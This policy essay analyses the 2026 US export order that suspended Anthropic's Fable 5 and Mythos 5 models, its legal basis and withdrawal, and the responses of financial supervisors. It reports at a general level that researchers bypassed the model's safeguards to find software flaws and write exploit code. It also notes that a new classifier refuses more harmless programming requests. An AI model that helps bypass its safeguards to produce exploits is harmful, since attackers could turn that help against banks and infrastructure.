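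Much of the order concerns defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should go out first. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend similar joint searches. Other officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

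Officials had 60 days to prepare two further measures for the models themselves: a set of classified tests and a voluntary framework for early access. The NSA's director would use the tests to decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". The framework would let developers give the government access to a covered model for testing for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would also help choose those partners.

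Secret tests are harder for developers to game and do not give attackers a list of useful tasks. But a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered, whereas it can under the EU's published threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A longer period lets the government test more thoroughly but delays access for partners, some of whom need the model to defend critical infrastructure.

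The order states that nothing in its section on models authorises compulsory licensing or approval. That statement did not affect older laws, and ten days later Commerce used them to impose a compulsory licence on Anthropic. The agencies still had seven weeks to complete the voluntary framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow when it released its models.

### The letter to Anthropic

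The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person, "wherever located", access to it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

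Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered a German engineer at a bank in New York as well as one in Frankfurt, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only spoken evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything new. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear rules.

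In an analysis published by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that certain exports need a licence because they might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can do this by sending one company a private notice called an "is-informed" letter.

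Both grounds were legally questionable. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers that training produces). The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. A programmer in Toronto who asked Fable 5 to fix a bug would receive an answer but no copy of the model. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote use under export law, which suggests the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

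The rule on military intelligence also applies to particular countries, whereas the letter applied worldwide. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers were also concerned. One customer, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to set the order aside. The government withdrew the order soon afterwards, which made the case much less urgent.

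### What the reported bypass could do

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

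Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it names as having attempted the exploit were able to write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If these findings are right, the bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model the order did not cover.

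The government's best argument is that a small gap in the safeguards may indicate a larger one. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from a model that, by Anthropic's own account, finds and exploits flaws better than any other. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. If officials had waited for proof of such a jailbreak, they might have learned of it from an attack.

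Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one, and the US government had taken part in that work before the release. Any model with safeguards could have a larger gap in them, so that possibility cannot explain why officials singled out Fable 5. They may have had other evidence, but they did not mention any in the letter.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. The administration says Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic did not respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says the disclosures it received were harmless or minor. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic dismissed the report because it thought the finding trivial. A dated record of who told whom would settle part of the disagreement.

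Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That seems to conflict with the order, but it is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI could think the safeguards strong and still consider the model too dangerous to export.

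### From the partial exemption to the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had made significant progress and that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. Fable 5, the public version, stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

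Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access returned on 1 July.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. Anthropic already blocked many requests it knew were probably harmless to let fewer dangerous ones through, and the order led it to block still more. The extra refusals will most affect programmers whose routine work resembles a search for flaws.

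Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as computing power and dedicated staff for joint research. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the Executive Order, because the company had already worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks helping the government develop the order's approach.

### OpenAI's limited release

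OpenAI faced a similar restriction through a request instead of an order. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners after showing the government its plans. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government individually approved about 20 partners. If that is correct, officials decided who got access, whereas OpenAI's account says only that they were informed.

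OpenAI had concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. The government was therefore asking for more caution than OpenAI's own rules required. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. But it said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

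A request is quicker to make and easier to drop than a formal order, and it leaves less for a court to review. A company that has just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product may not feel free to refuse one. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the Executive Order. After that testimony, a developer could reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework was.

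### What the shutdown achieved and what it cost

The shutdown stopped people from using Fable 5 to carry out attacks between 12 June and 1 July, but nobody has shown that anyone was about to do so. Anthropic says it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, and an attacker who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have switched to another model. The shutdown may have prevented a more serious bypass that nobody had yet found, but this is hard to measure.

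The harms are easier to identify, though no one has added them up. Businesses lost a service that some had built into their own products. National Law Review points out that a company could be affected without knowing it, because a sales program or coding tool might send requests to Fable 5 automatically. Such a company could lose the service even if all its employees were American. If access had returned under a licence, the company would also have had to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the model indirectly.

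The export order also cut off access for defenders. The ESRB reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave their most advanced cyber models mainly to US institutions, and later to some EU institutions, though not in every member state. After the order, the ESRB described Project Glasswing as "effectively halted". It published this on 7 July, six days after Anthropic had restored access, so the passage probably describes the situation in June. The ESRB concluded more broadly that EU institutions cannot count on early access to future models, and the withdrawal of one order did not change that.

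A shutdown order that is justified at first can become harmful if it stays in place after the estimated risk falls. In an invented example, officials hear of a bypass and think there is a 5 percent chance that it is serious. A serious bypass would cause $200 million of damage a day while the model stays public, so the expected damage is $10 million a day. Shutting the model down costs users and defenders $5 million a day, so the order is worthwhile. After three days of tests, the chance falls to 1 percent and the expected damage to $2 million a day. If the shutdown lasts 18 days in total, it saves a net $15 million in the first three days and loses a net $45 million over the other 15.

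Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", but an order that expired automatically after a few days would avoid most of that loss. Officials could still act within hours, and they could renew the order if the tests took longer or the risk turned out to be real. Each renewal would require them to state what they had learned.

Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could learn it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of learning, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws,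 which any programmer might try. The scale would therefore need a rule for combining the scores, because adding them together could exaggerate the importance of a technique that adds no ability and so is harmless however many people know it.

### Meetings and supervisory deadlines

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large US banks within a day of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April. The chief executives of Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. A private meeting can warn banks quickly, but it does not oblige them to act, and banks that were not invited learn less.

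Rodríguez Fernández, who relies largely on press reports for these events, also writes that Anthropic agreed to a White House request not to distribute Mythos Preview more widely. If so, the narrow release under Project Glasswing was not entirely the company's own choice, at least after the request.

In May Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB) on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system, at the request of Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England. The briefing gave authorities outside the United States information that only the developer had. By then, supervisors in Australia, the euro area, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had also issued statements or called in bank executives. The FSB has since said frontier models may sharply increase cyber risks, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over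 frontier AI models*.

Britain's finance ministry, the Bank of England and the FCA published a joint statement on 15 May. They said current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and told firms to plan for the risk. The statement was public, unlike the discussion at the American meeting. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes the main passages.

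The European Central Bank (ECB) made the most specific requests. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the largest euro area banks and gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and dates (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). In the short term, the banks were to patch faster, improve their monitoring and check whether their suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, they were to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from attacks, including ones that use zero-days or disrupt a cloud service.

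Buch also gave banks more time for the work. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider delaying other inspections case by case. This was sensible, because the specialists who answer a supervisor's questions may also be the ones who install the patches. The letter says that frontier models greatly increase the speed and scale of existing risks but bring no entirely new ones. The ECB could therefore rely on DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, without waiting for new legislation.

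The European Supervisory Authorities, three bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets, take the same approach in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They point to the ECB's demand that banks deal with weaknesses inspectors have already found, and say other supervisors may set similar expectations.

The ECB's deadline fell 207 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in the meantime. The export order in the Commerce Department's letter took effect the day it was issued. But the ECB's demands would still be useful after a change of model, while the export order removed two models from a market where others could do at least some of the same work.

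The action plans are not evidence that banks became safer. The ECB has promised to compare them and tell banks what it learns. It could also publish anonymous figures on how long banks took to install urgent patches before the letter and six months after it.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August, the European Commission's powers under the AI Act have included ordering recalls of AI models. The law applies to developers wherever they are based if they place a model on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. The ESRB sees the Act as one possible way to address its concerns about cyber capabilities.

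In Europe, the Commission would order a recall under a published law written for AI, and the company would already have had to report on the model's risks. Commerce issued the American order under an export law whose application to AI models was in doubt. The Commission's process gives a developer more warning, but would probably be slower if someone suddenly discovered a dangerous bypass.

None of this solves the problem European banks had in June. The Commission can keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it cannot use its recall power to make an American company supply a useful one against US government orders. The ESRB therefore calls on the EU to build up its own expertise and capacity. That could take years, and the ESRB names only one prominent European developer, France's Mistral.

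### Secrecy and the case for fixed rules

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They wanted a reply by 26 June.

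At the July hearing, Kessler said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that an is-informed letter did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do, however, review ordinary licence applications. A narrower, better-documented decision about one export to one buyer can therefore get more scrutiny than one that shuts a product down worldwide.

Officials have a good reason for some secrecy, because anyone could use a working jailbreak if they published it. But they could describe it to the company in detail and to Congress in private, and the four members had offered a classified meeting. Once Anthropic had blocked the technique, Commerce could also have published a summary of its evidence with less risk.

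Critics had complained about informal methods even before the Anthropic order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, points to "AI Governance by Phone Call", an analysis of the draft on the legal site Lawfare. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies rather than writing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

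He has a point about speed, since a rule written for June's models could be out of date by December. But a law can leave the technical threshold to officials and specify who may order a shutdown, what they must tell the company, how long the order lasts and who reviews it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also use existing law to publish a temporary control on any model with certain technical features, once it has identified the ones that concern it. Every developer would then know which models are restricted.

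### Equal treatment of companies and countries

Published criteria would also help reduce suspicions of favouritism. Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak, competes with Anthropic in some markets, but it had also committed many billions of dollars to Anthropic and so had little obvious reason to damage the company. A larger concern is that Lutnick decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 during the partial exemption and could remove any of them. Even a fair list gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the official who keeps it, because a bank on the list could search its software with the model while a competitor off the list could not.

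The government can reply that OpenAI also had to limit its release, so it was not protecting one developer from another. The restrictions had a similar purpose, but OpenAI only postponed the general release of a new model, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were already using. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, stayed on sale throughout. Without a common standard, outsiders cannot tell whether officials saw a real difference between the models or just received a complaint about one of them.

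Unequal access between countries is harder to justify on grounds of systemic risk. A government is responsible first for its own country's security, and some foreign users work for hostile intelligence services. But the government could restrict those users by country or institution, as the military intelligence rule usually does. The June order instead treated the Bank of England, a hospital in Canada and a Russian military agency alike.

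The systemic argument also gives the United States a reason to share access to frontier models. American and European banks run much of the same software and settle payments with each other, so a successful attack on banks in Frankfurt could spread to banks in New York. The ESRB fears that governments could withhold access to put pressure on other countries, as they already can with advanced chips and rare earth minerals. A government that did this could gain influence, but it would leave weaknesses in foreign banks that its own banks depend on.
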